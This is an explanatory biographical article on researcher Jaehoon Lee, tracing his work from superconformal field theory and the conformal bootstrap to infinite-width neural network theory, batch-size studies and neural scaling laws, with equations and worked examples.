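# Jaehoon Lee: from theoretical physics to Google Brain, Google DeepMind and Anthropic

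## Education and research in theoretical physics, to 2017

Jaehoon Lee is a machine learning researcher at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude language models, and a theoretical physicist by training. He received his doctorate from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2015, then spent two years as a postdoctoral researcher at the University of British Columbia in Vancouver. In 2017 he joined Google Brain, Google's deep learning research group, through its residency programme. He worked at Google for seven years, finishing as a Staff Research Scientist at Google DeepMind, and moved to Anthropic in June 2024.

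Most of these dates come from Lee's own site, but the years of his doctorate and Vancouver post come from his Google Research profile, *Jaehoon Lee*. Several researchers share his name. His entry in the computer science bibliography dblp, *Jaehoon Lee 0001*, distinguishes him from those at Yonsei University, the University of Utah, Kyushu Institute of Technology and Samsung Electronics, but lists his papers only from 2017. The evidence that he wrote the earlier physics papers is his affiliation and, as a smaller clue, the user name shared by his MIT and UBC e-mail addresses and the address of his present site.

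Lee studied physics and mathematical sciences at Seoul National University before going to MIT's Center for Theoretical Physics, where Allan Adams supervised his thesis. *Studies of superconformal field theories using GLSM and conformal bootstrap* (Lee, 2015) deals with quantum field theories, which describe nature in terms of fields spread over space and time. A field theory is conformal if it looks the same at every length scale, and superconformal if it also has supersymmetry, a symmetry that pairs the two basic kinds of particle, bosons and fermions. The theories in the thesis are strongly interacting, which rules out the textbook method of starting from particles that don't interact and adding small corrections. Lee looks for alternatives to this method in both halves of the thesis.

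### Gauged linear sigma models

String theory needs more dimensions than the four we experience, and physicists usually suppose that the extra ones form a small closed space. A string moving through space sweeps out a two-dimensional surface called its worldsheet. Fields on the worldsheet describe where each point of the string lies, and a theory of these fields is called a sigma model. When the space is curved, most quantities of interest depend on the exact distances within it. These distances are very hard to find for Calabi–Yau manifolds, the spaces that string theorists have studied most.

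A gauged linear sigma model (GLSM) avoids the problem by starting in flat space. For example, pairs of complex numbers $(\phi_1, \phi_2)$ form a flat space. Keeping only the pairs that satisfy $|\phi_1|^2+|\phi_2|^2=r$, and treating two pairs as the same point if they differ only by a common phase, leaves an ordinary sphere whose size is set by $r$. In the physical model, a gauge symmetry makes those pairs equivalent. The fields are nearly free and easy to handle at short distances, but at low energies they are restricted to the curved space.

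The method suits Kähler spaces, a geometrically tidy class that includes the Calabi–Yau manifolds. But these make up a vanishingly small part of the possible string geometries, as Adams, Dyer and Lee (2012), in *GLSMs for non-Kähler Geometries*, observed, and they wanted a model that would reach the rest. The obstacle is flux. Strings carry charge under a field called $B$, much as electrons carry electric charge, and $H$ measures the strength of that field. If the space is not Kähler, supersymmetry requires a non-zero $H$ that obeys

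$$dH=\alpha'\left(\mathrm{tr}\,R\wedge R-\mathrm{Tr}\,F\wedge F\right).$$

Here $R$ is the curvature of the space, $F$ is the strength of the gauge fields on it, and $\alpha'$ sets the length scale of the string. Roughly, any mismatch between curvature and gauge fields acts as a source of flux. In a basic GLSM, a constant angle determines $B$, so $H$ is zero.

Earlier researchers had put the flux in by hand. They let the angle vary and made it shift under the gauge symmetry. This breaks the symmetry in the classical equations, but a quantum effect called an anomaly breaks it too, and with the right shift the two effects cancel. Adams and colleagues found that the same mechanism arises in an ordinary GLSM. Its couplings control the masses of a set of charged fermions, and adjusting them can make one pair heavy. At energies too low to produce that pair, the heavy fermions drop out of the equations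 but leave behind the term that the earlier models had added by hand. This term cancels the anomaly of the light fermions and produces the flux.

They did not prove that every such model ends up as a sensible conformal theory at low energies. For one simple class they built the symmetry algebra that a superconformal theory must have, and found unexpected topological conditions without which it does not exist. That is good evidence and they offered it as such. They also conjectured, without a full calculation, that repairing the anomaly in the flat model leads to the same low-energy theory as repairing it directly in the curved one. (Ethan Dyer, then also at MIT, was later Lee's co-author on neural scaling laws.)

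### The conformal bootstrap

For the other half of the thesis, Lee worked with Shai Chester, Silviu Pufu and Ran Yacoby, all then at Princeton, on the conformal bootstrap. This method constrains what a theory can be using only its symmetries and the requirement that it be self-consistent, without the equations of any particular theory.

The scaling dimensions of its operators and the operator product expansion (OPE) coefficients, written $\lambda$, together specify a conformal theory. An operator is, loosely, something one could measure at a point, and its scaling dimension describes how it responds to a change of length scale. The product of two nearby operators behaves like a sum of single operators, and $\lambda$ measures how much of each appears in the sum.

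Now put operators at four points. One can combine the first with the second and the third with the fourth, or else the second with the third and the fourth with the first. Both routes compute the same quantity and have to agree, a condition that physicists call crossing symmetry. It takes the form

$$\sum_{\mathcal M}\lambda_{\mathcal M}^2\,\vec d_{\mathcal M}=0,$$

with one term for each family $\mathcal M$ of operators related by symmetry, and with vectors $\vec d_{\mathcal M}$ that the symmetries fix once the dimensions are given. The squares cannot be negative, because quantum probabilities cannot be. Suppose, then, that someone proposes a list of dimensions, and a computer finds a direction in which every one of the corresponding vectors points forward. Positive multiples of those vectors can never add up to zero. No theory with that list exists.

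*The N = 8 Superconformal Bootstrap in Three Dimensions* (Chester, Lee and colleagues, 2014) applies the bootstrap to three-dimensional theories with the largest possible amount of supersymmetry, labelled $\mathcal N=8$. Some of these theories describe stacks of membranes in M-theory, the eleven-dimensional relative of string theory. Bounds on them therefore indirectly constrain M-theory, about which physicists know few exact facts. The paper sorts theories by a number $c_T$, which measures the response of the stress tensor (the operator for energy and momentum) and roughly counts the degrees of freedom. A single free scalar field has $c_T=1$. The numerical bounds almost touch the free theory at the low end of $c_T$ and, at the high end, a known family of theories as its number of fields becomes very large. This is reassuring because it shows that the bounds allow these known theories and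 are close enough to them to be useful.

In that paper they also noted that four-dimensional theories have a small closed set of crossing equations that can be solved exactly, and that they knew of no such set in three dimensions. *Exact Correlators of BPS Operators from the 3d Superconformal Bootstrap* (Chester, Lee and colleagues, 2014), their next paper, supplied one. It placed the operators along a line and tied each one's internal orientation to its position. The correlators then depend only on the order of the operators, not on the distances between them, and almost all of the infinite sum drops out. For four operators from the stress tensor's family, only a constant and three coefficients remain, labelled $\lambda_{\text{Stress}}$, $\lambda_{(B,+)}$ and $\lambda_{(B,2)}$ after the families they belong to.

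Write $s$, $p$ and $b$ for the squares of those three, in that order. Up to a common factor, the four-operator quantity is then

$$f(w)=w^2\left(1+\tfrac{b}{16}\right)+\tfrac{s}{4}\left(2w-w^2\right)+\tfrac{p}{16}\left(6-6w+w^2\right),$$

where $w$ is a ratio formed from the orientations that remain free. Pairing the operators the other way turns $w$ into $1-w$, so crossing symmetry demands $f(w)=f(1-w)$. Since $f$ is quadratic, it is enough to check the two ends. At $w=0$ it equals $6p/16$ and at $w=1$ it equals $1+b/16+s/4+p/16$. Setting these equal and multiplying by 16 gives

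$$5\lambda_{(B,+)}^2=16+4\lambda_{\text{Stress}}^2+\lambda_{(B,2)}^2.$$

Every $\mathcal N=8$ superconformal theory in three dimensions must obey this, including undiscovered ones. None of the squares is negative, so $\lambda_{(B,+)}^2$ is at least $16/5$, and every such theory must therefore contain a $(B,+)$ operator.

Getting a number from the relation requires information about a particular theory. Chester and colleagues chose the $U(2)_2\times U(1)_{-2}$ ABJ theory, for which their first paper had computed $c_T=64/3$ by a separate technique. The general formula for the stress-tensor coefficient, $\lambda_{\text{Stress}}^2=256/c_T$, then gives $\lambda_{\text{Stress}}^2=12$. They also counted the theory's protected operators and showed that it has no $(B,2)$ operator that could contribute, so $\lambda_{(B,2)}=0$. The relation becomes $5\lambda_{(B,+)}^2=16+48$, so $\lambda_{(B,+)}^2=64/5$.

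| Theory | $c_T$ | $\lambda_{\text{Stress}}^2$ | $\lambda_{(B,+)}^2$ | $\lambda_{(B,2)}^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free theory | 16 | 16 | 16 | 0 |
| $U(2)_2\times U(1)_{-2}$ ABJ theory | 64/3 | 12 | 64/5 | 0 |
| Mean-field theory | infinite | 0 | 16/3 | 32/3 |

The top and bottom rows are cases that physicists can solve by other means, and both satisfy the relation. The middle row is new. The number 64/5 measures how strongly the product of two stress-tensor operators (strictly, the simplest members of that family) contains the $(B,+)$ operator. It can't be measured in a laboratory, but it is of interest because it is exact, in a theory that interacts too strongly for the usual approximations. Chester and colleagues called the result the first computation of a non-trivial OPE coefficient in this theory, because they knew of no earlier detailed information on these coefficients. The same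 method then gave them a table of others, some fractions and some whole numbers.

The exact relation also helped explain a sharp corner near $c_T=22.8$ in the numerical limits on operator dimensions. Chester and colleagues traced the corner to the disappearance of the $(B,2)$ family. The ABJ theory lacks that family and has a similar $c_T$, about 21.3. They thought the corner and the theory were probably connected, but the two values differ slightly and they did not prove the connection.

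The field has grown considerably since Lee left it. In *New Developments in the Numerical Conformal Bootstrap* (2023), Rychkov and Su call the numerical method "an indispensable tool" for strongly coupled conformal theories.

### Vancouver and the change of field

At UBC, Lee worked in the string theory group with Mark Van Raamsdonk on holography, the proposal that certain conformal theories without gravity are equivalent to theories with gravity in a space with one more dimension. In *Entanglement entropy from one-point functions in holographic states*, Beach, Lee and colleagues (2016) asked how much of a quantum state one can reconstruct from local information alone. Entanglement entropy measures how strongly one region of a system is entangled with the rest, and in general the average values of local quantities at each point are not enough to determine it. But for a state with a simple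 gravitational description, these averages determine the fields at the edge of the higher-dimensional space. The equations of gravity then determine the fields further inside, and the areas of certain surfaces in the resulting space give the entropies.

One can apply this recipe to any state, and if the result disagrees with a direct calculation, the state does not correspond to a classical space. Van Raamsdonk gives a simple example of such a failure in his *Lectures on Gravity and Entanglement* (2016). The averages for the vacuum lead to the same empty space for every conformal theory, but the true entropies of irregular regions generally differ from those calculated from that space.

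Beach and colleagues worked out the recipe for ball-shaped regions in states close to the vacuum. To first order the change in entropy is

$$2\pi\int_B\frac{R^2-r^2}{2R}\,\langle T_{00}\rangle,$$

where $R$ is the ball's radius, $r$ the distance from its centre and $\langle T_{00}\rangle$ the average energy density. Energy at the centre counts most and energy at the rim not at all. This much holds in every conformal theory, so it cannot pick out the ones with a gravitational description. Hence the interest in the second-order term, for which they gave a general formula and, with one dimension of space, a completely explicit one for the part that comes from energy and momentum. A direct calculation without gravity reproduced the explicit result for a special class of states. Whether the second-order terms hold universally or really do test for gravity, they left open.

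A year later Lee was at Google. He does not explain the change on his site, and his Google profile gives only the dates. The only concrete evidence of a transition is an undated entry in the site's list of professional services, which lists him as an organiser of a Vancouver deep learning study group. Interest in deep learning was high around him. A machine learning reading group at UBC devoted its autumn 2016 term to the subject, and the introductory slides, UBC's *Deep Learning* (2016), call it "the hottest topic in machine learning right now". There is no sign that this was Lee's group or that he attended it.

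### Neural networks and how they learn

The rest of Lee's career involves neural networks. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, that researchers fit to data. It consists of layers of simple units, each of which combines the outputs of the previous layer. The number of units in a layer is called the network's width.

Fitting a model requires a measure of its error, called the loss. Gradient descent lowers the loss by changing the parameters in small steps, each in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. For example, a model with one parameter might predict $ax$ and be fitted to a single example, where $x=2$ and the correct answer is 6. With squared error, the loss is $(2a-6)^2$. At $a=1$ the loss is 16 and its slope is $-16$, so a downhill step of 0.05 times the size of the slope moves $a$ to 1.8 and cuts the loss to 5.76. Training a real network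 adjusts millions or billions of parameters at once in the same way. UBC lecturers taught as the standard method a version in which each step uses one randomly chosen example, and they warned students that it often fails without adjustment.

A language model is a neural network that estimates which piece of text comes next. Its loss is high when it gives a low probability to the text that actually follows. Lee's last work at Google was on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model, in which gradient descent fits the network to a broad body of text.

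## The Google Brain residency and the theory of very wide neural networks

Lee entered machine learning through the Google Brain Residency, a 12-month programme that Google launched in October 2015 for people who wanted to start a career in deep learning research. Seven months into the first year, Dean and Phillips (2017) reported in *Google Brain Residency Program* that the first residents had degrees in subjects from computer science and physics to biology and neuroscience. In July 2017, Metz and Liu (2017) welcomed the second class, 35 people including Lee, in *The Google Brain Residency Program*. By the following year, Google had opened the programme to more of its research teams and renamed it the AI Residency (Google, 2018).

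According to its guide for the 2018 intake, Google recruited so widely because people in many disciplines had begun to see the importance of deep learning, and the field needed researchers with practical experience of it. Applicants needed a degree in a scientific or technical subject or equivalent experience, but motivation and interest in deep learning counted most. Residents began with two weeks of orientation and introductory classes, followed by a one-week project. They then chose longer projects from a list or proposed their own. Their mentors depended on the project they chose, and a resident could have several mentors at once. The arrangements in Lee's year were presumably similar.

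The researchers Lee joined were already studying neural networks with methods from physics. Samuel Schoenholz, a resident from the first class, and Jascha Sohl-Dickstein had worked out with others how signals change as they pass through a network whose parameters are still random, and used this to predict how deep a network can be and still be trainable. Jeffrey Pennington had applied random matrix theory to neural networks with Schoenholz. Yasaman Bahri, a resident in 2017 and 2018, came from physics like Lee and had just completed a doctorate at Berkeley on quantum systems of many interacting particles. Within months of arriving, Lee wrote a paper with these four and Roman Novak. Lechao Xiao, who led a project that trained plain convolutional networks 10,000 layers deep, became a regular co-author soon afterwards.

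### Random networks as Gaussian processes

Before training, a network's parameters are random numbers, so the function it computes is random too. In *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes* (2017), Lee, Bahri and colleagues showed that this function follows a Gaussian process when every layer is extremely wide. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any set of inputs are jointly normal.

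Radford Neal had proved this in 1994 for networks with one hidden layer, meaning one layer between input and output. Leaving out constant terms, the output of such a network with $N$ hidden units is

$$f(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{N}w_j\,\phi(u_j(x)).$$

Here $u_j(x)$ is a random weighted sum of the input's components, $\phi$ is the fixed nonlinear function that each unit applies, and the weights $w_j$ have mean zero and variance $\sigma_w^2/N$. The terms are independent draws from one distribution, and dividing the variance by $N$ stops the sum from growing with the width. By the central limit theorem, the sum's distribution approaches a normal distribution as $N$ grows. The same theorem shows that the outputs at any finite set of inputs become jointly normal, which is the defining property of a Gaussian process.

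In a network with more layers, all units in the second hidden layer receive the same outputs from the first, but they are still independent in the limit. Each unit has its own random weights, so the sums of any two units have zero covariance. In the limit these sums are also jointly normal, and jointly normal variables with zero covariance are independent. The central limit theorem therefore applies again at the next layer, and at each layer after that.

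This argument takes the layers to infinite width one after another. Lee and Bahri's group also gave a derivation that does not depend on that order, and Alexander Matthews and others, in a parallel paper, treated the case in which all the layers widen together.

A normal distribution with mean zero depends only on its covariances, so the whole process comes down to a kernel, a function $K(x,x')$ that measures how similar two inputs are. For a network it is called the NNGP kernel, after "neural network Gaussian process". One computes it layer by layer:

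$$K^{l}(x,x')=\sigma_b^2+\sigma_w^2\,\mathbb{E}\left[\phi(u)\,\phi(v)\right].$$

In this formula $u$ and $v$ are normal variables whose variances and covariance come from $K^{l-1}$, and $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance of the bias, the constant each unit adds to its sum. The recursion starts from $K^0=\sigma_b^2+\sigma_w^2\,(x\cdot x'/d)$, where $d$ is the number of input components. Schoenholz and others had already found the same recursion while studying signals in random networks, but had not used it to make predictions from data.

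For the common rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, the average has an exact formula. With $\sigma_w^2=2$ and no biases, $K(x,x)$ stays the same from layer to layer, and only the correlation $c=\cos\theta$ between two inputs changes:

$$c_{l}=\frac{1}{\pi}\left(\sin\theta_{l-1}+(\pi-\theta_{l-1})\cos\theta_{l-1}\right).$$

Two inputs at right angles start with a correlation of 0, so $\theta_0=\pi/2$ and, after one layer, $c_1=1/\pi\approx0.32$. The correlation rises above zero because a ReLU never outputs a negative number, which makes the average product of two outputs positive. With $\theta_1=\arccos 0.318\approx1.247$, the formula then gives $c_2\approx0.49$. A third layer brings the correlation to about 0.60.

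Predictions then need only linear algebra. For training inputs with targets $t$, the mean prediction at a new input $x^*$ is

$$K_{*}\left(K+\sigma_\epsilon^2 I\right)^{-1}t,$$

where $K$ holds the kernel values between pairs of training inputs, $K_*$ those between the new input and the training inputs, and $\sigma_\epsilon^2$ allows for noise in the targets. Suppose there is one noiseless training example with target 1, and the new input is at right angles to it. The two-layer network in the example above then predicts 0.49. The process also gives a variance for the prediction, here about three quarters of what it was before seeing any data. This is the exact Bayesian answer for an infinitely wide network, and no one has to train the network to get it.

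Lee and colleagues tested the method on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. They compared it with ordinary trained networks of the same type. The accuracies for ReLU networks were as follows.

| Data set and number of training images | Best trained network | Gaussian process |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1,000 | 92.5% | 92.8% |
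| MNIST, 10,000 | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| MNIST, 50,000 | 98.6% | 98.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 1,000 | 32.3% | 36.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 10,000 | 45.5% | 47.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 45,000 | 53.1% | 55.7% |

Trained networks also came closer to the Gaussian process as they grew wider, and the predicted variance tracked the errors well. But these were fully connected networks, in which every unit receives the output of every unit in the layer before, so they had no built-in information about which pixels are neighbours. This is a serious handicap with photographs, though a minor one with digits. The results show that an infinitely wide network can be as good as a finite one of the same simple kind, but not that it can match the best networks of the time.

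In the ReLU example, the correlation keeps rising towards 1 as the network gets deeper, and eventually the kernel can hardly distinguish any two inputs. The earlier theory of random signals predicted which weight and bias variances would delay this longest, and the Gaussian process was most accurate close to those values.

### Training as a linear model

By 2019 there were meetings devoted to the overlap between physics and deep learning, and Lee helped to organise two of them. His Google Research profile lists the Aspen Center for Physics winter conference on theoretical physics for machine learning and a workshop at ICML, one of the main machine learning conferences. ICML lists Pennington, Bahri, Max Welling, Surya Ganguli and Joan Bruna as his fellow organisers of the workshop, *Theoretical Physics for Deep Learning*. They wanted to find out whether physicists' methods for studying large,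 complex systems would help to explain deep learning.

One such method is to study a system in an extreme limit. *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (Lee, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) applies it to training by gradient descent, taking the network's width to infinity. The equations become simple in this limit because the parameters barely move.

To see why, consider the last layer of a network with $n$ hidden units, whose output is $\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\sum_i w_i x_i$. Each weight affects the output by only about $1/\sqrt n$, so gradient descent changes that weight by only about $1/\sqrt n$. But all $n$ changes push the output in the same direction, so together they change it by about $n\times\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\times\frac{1}{\sqrt n}=1$, even though each weight changes very little.

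When parameters stay this close to their initial values $\theta_0$, a straight-line approximation is enough:

$$f(x,\theta)\approx f(x,\theta_0)+\nabla_\theta f(x,\theta_0)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0).$$

This first-order expansion is linear in the parameters, though still not in the input $x$. Its behaviour under gradient descent depends on a second kernel,

$$\Theta(x,x')=\nabla_\theta f(x,\theta_0)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x',\theta_0),$$

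which measures how much a step that corrects the prediction at $x'$ also alters the prediction at $x$. Arthur Jacot, Franck Gabriel and Clément Hongler had introduced it in 2018 as the neural tangent kernel (NTK) and shown that in the infinite-width limit it stays constant during training. Lee and Xiao's group worked out what this implies for the parameters themselves. They also proved that the linear description holds for the usual way of scaling a network's weights, and for finite training steps as well as infinitely small ones.

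Let $e$ be the list of errors on the training examples and $\eta$ the learning rate, which sets the size of the steps. With squared error, and treating training as continuous,

$$\frac{de}{dt}=-\eta\,\Theta\,e,\qquad e(t)=\exp(-\eta\,\Theta\,t)\,e(0).$$

So the errors decay exponentially, but at different rates. Suppose there are two training examples, and the kernel value is 1 between each example and itself and 0.5 between the two. The average of the two errors decays at rate 1.5 and the difference between them at rate 0.5. At $\eta t=2$, about 5% of the average and 37% of the difference remain, so the network learns what the two examples have in common much faster than what distinguishes them.

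The theorem behind this holds for learning rates below a critical value set by the kernel. The gap between the real network and its linear version then stays at most of order $1/\sqrt n$ throughout training, where $n$ is the width, so quadrupling the width halves the bound.

The experiments agreed well with the theory. Lee and colleagues trained 100 networks, each 8,192 units wide, from different random starting points on 128 examples. The average and spread of the networks' outputs followed the calculated curves throughout training. They also trained a wide residual network, a practical image-recognition design, on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, and its loss and accuracy closely matched those of its linear version. The agreement improved with wider networks and worsened with more data. They kept the learning rates small, as the theory requires, although practitioners don't always prefer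 small rates.

Over many random starts, the outputs of fully trained wide networks still follow a Gaussian process. Unexpectedly, and unlike in the 2017 result, this is generally not the process that Bayesian inference gives. The two processes agree if gradient descent adjusts only the last layer.

### Software and tiny training sets

At first, researchers had to derive the kernel formulas by hand for every new type of network, which could take an experienced person weeks or months. *Neural Tangents* (Novak, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) removed most of this work with an open-source library that Lee co-authored. The user describes a network layer by layer, as in ordinary deep learning software, and the library translates each operation in a layer into the matching operation on the kernel. For a ReLU layer, for example, it uses the angle formula above. By chaining these operations, the library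 computes the NNGP kernel and the NTK of the infinitely wide network. It also provides an ordinary finite version for comparison. Where no exact rule exists, the library estimates the kernel by averaging over many random finite networks.

The software did not reduce the amount of computation. A kernel method compares every pair of examples, and some convolutional kernels also compare every pair of pixel positions. For all of CIFAR-10, this requires a matrix with about 60 million rows and as many columns, and roughly 1,200 hours on a graphics processor.

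Nguyen, Novak and colleagues (2021), in *Dataset Distillation with Infinitely Wide Convolutional Networks*, with Lee as senior author, found a use for the kernels that justified even larger bills. Dataset distillation means replacing a large training set with a very small synthetic one. The obvious approach is to train a network on the small set, measure its errors on the full one, and work back through the entire training run to find out how to improve the small set. A kernel gives the result of training as a formula, so the loss is simply

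$$L=\tfrac12\left\|y_t-K_{ts}(K_{ss}+\lambda I)^{-1}y_s\right\|^2.$$

The subscript $s$ marks the small set and $t$ marks images from the full set, $y$ stands for their labels, and $\lambda$ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. Nguyen and colleagues started from a few real images and adjusted the pixels, and in most runs the labels too, by gradient descent.

With ten images, one for each class, the kernel reached 64.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The previous best was 40.5%, from an earlier method by Nguyen, Lee and Zhourong Chen that used a fully connected kernel. Much of the benefit, but not all, carried over to ordinary finite networks. One trained on ten distilled images reached 49.9%, compared with 28.8% for the best earlier methods designed for such networks. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, finite networks trained on ten distilled images per class reached 28.3%, below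 the 32.3% achieved with an existing method.

### The objection about features

Trained networks are usually thought to succeed because their hidden layers learn features, which means they come to respond to patterns that help with the task. Aitchison (2019), in *Why bigger is not always better*, objected that infinitely wide Bayesian networks can't do this, because their kernel is fixed before they see any data. The NTK has the same problem. Lee and Xiao's calculation implies that in the infinite-width limit the outputs of the hidden units, like the weights, change by a vanishing amount during training, so the network learns by recombining the random features it started with.

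The 2017 experiments had shown no clear advantage from learned features, but only for fully connected networks. *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks* (Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues, 2020) made a much broader comparison on CIFAR-10 and checked some of the main findings on other image collections. The comparison included convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in an image. Some of these also had a final pooling step, which averages over positions so that an object's location matters less.

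The outcome depended on the architecture. Fully connected kernels were more accurate than finite networks, even after the researchers applied the usual training techniques. Only averaging the predictions of several networks closed the gap. For convolutional networks without pooling, the kernel was more accurate than plainly trained networks, but combining early stopping with weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero, raised the finite networks' accuracy by 10 to 15 points, above the kernel's. With pooling, finite networks were more accurate even when plainly trained. Careful preprocessing of the images brought the kernel within 1 or 2 points of them, but averaging several finite networks put them well ahead again.

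Weight decay and large learning rates both take a network away from its starting point, outside the region where the linear theory applies. They often helped, which is evidence for Aitchison's side. A less expected result also supports it. The NNGP kernel, which corresponds to training only the last layer, usually did better than the NTK, which corresponds to training all the layers, so training the hidden layers in the infinite-width limit did not generally improve accuracy.

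Shifted images gave the clearest sign that the infinite-width limit misses something. If an image moves sideways, the pattern of activity in a convolutional layer moves with it, which should help a network recognise the same object in a new place. Without pooling, this property has no effect on the output of an infinitely wide network. Lee and colleagues found that very wide finite networks without pooling lost accuracy on shifted images as fast as fully connected ones did, while a narrow network trained with weight decay lost much less accuracy. They conjectured that a network can benefit from the property only when it is far from the kernel limit.

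Infinitely wide networks can still learn features. Other researchers had studied networks whose output is divided by $n$ instead of $\sqrt n$. In that limit the parameters move appreciably, although the early analyses covered only one hidden layer. Lee and his co-authors still considered wide networks the most promising direction for neural network theory, and he later used the infinite-width limit to help explain scaling laws.

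Aitchison's objection is mathematically correct for the limit that Lee studied. How much the missing features matter in practice varies by architecture and has to be tested. The language models of 2025 and 2026 rely on self-attention, a mechanism that lets a network weigh each part of a text against the others. The 2020 comparison can't show how much the missing features matter in those models, because Lee and colleagues left self-attention for future work.

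## Research on batch size, scaling laws and stable training

From his residency onwards, Lee also studied what happens when engineers make real training runs larger by processing more examples at once, collecting more data or building a bigger network. Each change raises its own difficulties.

### Larger batches

Batch size is the number of training examples used for each parameter update. Processors can handle different examples in parallel, so with enough hardware a step on a large batch takes little longer than one on a small batch. Whether training finishes sooner depends on how many steps the larger batch saves. In 2018, researchers disagreed about how many steps large batches saved and whether they produced worse models.

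Shallue, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Effects of Data Parallelism on Neural Network Training*, tried to settle both questions by experiment. Christopher Shallue and Lee contributed equally, and Lee did the work as a resident. For each task, they set a target error on data held back from training and counted the steps until a model first reached it. They used seven data sets, ranging from 45,000 images to about 26 billion sentences, with six families of network and three versions of gradient descent. A learning rate that suits one batch size can be a poor choice for another, so they searched for good settings at every batch size, usually with 100 trials, and kept the fastest run. This search was the main reason they trained so many models, 168,160 in total.

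In every curve, doubling the batch size at first halved the number of steps. Then each doubling saved less, and eventually a larger batch saved nothing. Averaging explains this, at least roughly. The slope computed from a small batch is a noisy estimate of the true slope. Averaging over more examples reduces the noise, but once the noise is small, there is little left to remove.

Doubling the batch size stopped halving the number of training steps at batch sizes anywhere from 16 to 8,192, and the largest useful batch size ranged from about 512 to 65,536. The training algorithm clearly affected these limits. For a small residual network on CIFAR-10, halving ended at 16 with plain gradient descent but at 256 with momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next. The effect of width was less consistent. Among Transformers, the networks behind modern language models, narrower ones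 could use larger batches, although other researchers had suggested that wider networks could. The popular rules for raising the learning rate with the batch size also failed on some tasks, so Shallue and colleagues recommended tuning everything again whenever the batch size changes, which takes a lot of computation.

Lee and his coauthors found no evidence that large batches make models worse, and traced much of the disagreement on this question to how earlier researchers had set up their comparisons. Suppose two models each see 50,000 examples ten times, one with a batch size of 50 and the other with a batch size of 5,000. The first gets 10,000 updates and the second gets 100. The first will probably do better, but only because it gets far more updates. If both models get the same number of updates, the one with the larger batch size has the advantage because it sees more data.

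Large batches sometimes needed extra measures to prevent overfitting. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, a standard residual network reached the target error with batches above 16,384 only when the researchers softened the training labels slightly. They reported the best run at each batch size, so their curves show what careful tuning can achieve, which may be better than what a typical user gets.

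### Four kinds of scaling

Batch size affects how fast a model reaches a given loss. A scaling law describes how low the loss can go. It usually has the form

$$L(x)=L_\infty+A\,x^{-\alpha},$$

where $x$ is the amount of data, the model size or the computation, and $L_\infty$ is a floor that increasing $x$ can't lower. The exponent $\alpha$ makes an enormous difference to the cost of progress. If the excess loss above the floor falls as $1/D$, where $D$ is the number of training examples, doubling the data halves it. With an exponent of 0.25, halving it takes 16 times as much data, and cutting it to a tenth takes 10,000 times as much.

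By 2020 several groups had measured scaling laws. Jared Kaplan, a physicist at Johns Hopkins University, was first author of one group's paper on language models. It was much less clear why the loss follows a power law and what sets the exponent. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021) proposed an answer. Yasaman Bahri, Ethan Dyer, Kaplan, Lee and Utkarsh Sharma contributed equally to it. Dyer had been Lee's co-author on string theory at MIT, and Sharma, from Kaplan's department, did part of the work as a Google intern. The journal PNAS published the paper in June 2024, three years after it first appeared.

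They distinguished four cases, according to what grows and what limits the model.

| What grows | What stays fixed | How the excess loss falls | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | A small model | $1/D$ | Variance-limited |
| Width $w$ | A small data set | $1/w$ | Variance-limited |
| Data | A very large model | $D^{-\alpha}$, usually with $\alpha<1$ | Resolution-limited |
| Parameters $P$ | A very large data set | $P^{-\alpha}$, usually with $\alpha<1$ | Resolution-limited |

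The simplest variance-limited case is a model with one parameter that predicts the average of some quantity. If the quantity has variance $\sigma^2$, an average estimated from $D$ examples has variance $\sigma^2/D$, so the expected squared error exceeds its minimum by exactly $\sigma^2/D$. Bahri and colleagues argued that something similar happens in a small network with plenty of data. Its training loss is an average over $D$ random examples, so it fluctuates around its infinite-data value with a variance proportional to $1/D$. If the trained network responds smoothly to those fluctuations, its loss approaches its minimum at the same rate.

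For width, they used the infinite-width limit from Lee's earlier work. The predictions of a network of width $w$ scatter around those of the infinitely wide one with a variance proportional to $1/w$, and the excess loss follows. But a deep network's parameter count grows roughly as the square of its width, so halving the excess takes about four times as many parameters. Neither argument depends on the details of the data, only on a smooth limit existing, which is why the exponent is the same everywhere. (They did not prove the data result rigorously for training in small batches.)

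Resolution-limited scaling has a geometric explanation. A very large model can fit all its training examples exactly, so its errors lie in the gaps between them. The size of those gaps depends on the dimension of the data. A photograph may have thousands of pixels, but realistic photographs vary in far fewer independent ways. They lie on a manifold, a curved surface of some lower dimension $d$ inside the space of all possible pixel values. Halving the gaps takes twice as many points on a line, four times as many on a flat surface and $2^d$ times as many in $d$ dimensions. With $D$ training examples, the typical distance $\epsilon$ from a new input to the nearest example therefore falls as $D^{-1/d}$.

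If neither the network nor the true function changes too abruptly, the error at the new input is at most proportional to $\epsilon$. This gives a theorem: the loss falls at least as fast as $D^{-1/d}$. Usually it should fall faster. A smooth loss that is lowest at the correct answer grows as the square of a small error, which raises the exponent to $2/d$. Many networks are also piecewise linear, and a well-placed straight line misses a smooth curve by only about $\epsilon^2$. Squaring that error gives

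$$L\propto\epsilon^4\propto D^{-4/d}.$$

The exponent of about $4/d$ is therefore an estimate that assumes smooth targets, a smooth loss and an accurate piecewise linear fit. *Precision Machine Learning* applies the same reasoning to model size. Filling the space with regions of side $\epsilon$ takes about $1/\epsilon^d$ regions, and the number of parameters grows in proportion to the number of regions. For data with 16 dimensions, the exponent would be 0.25, the demanding case above.

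Kernels gave the team a version they could calculate. A kernel breaks a function into patterns and gives each one an eigenvalue $\lambda_i$, which measures how strongly the pattern features in the kernel. Suppose the eigenvalues fall as $\lambda_i=i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and $D$ examples are enough to learn roughly the first $D$ patterns. The remaining loss is then proportional to

$$\sum_{i>D} i^{-(1+\alpha)}\approx\frac{D^{-\alpha}}{\alpha}.$$

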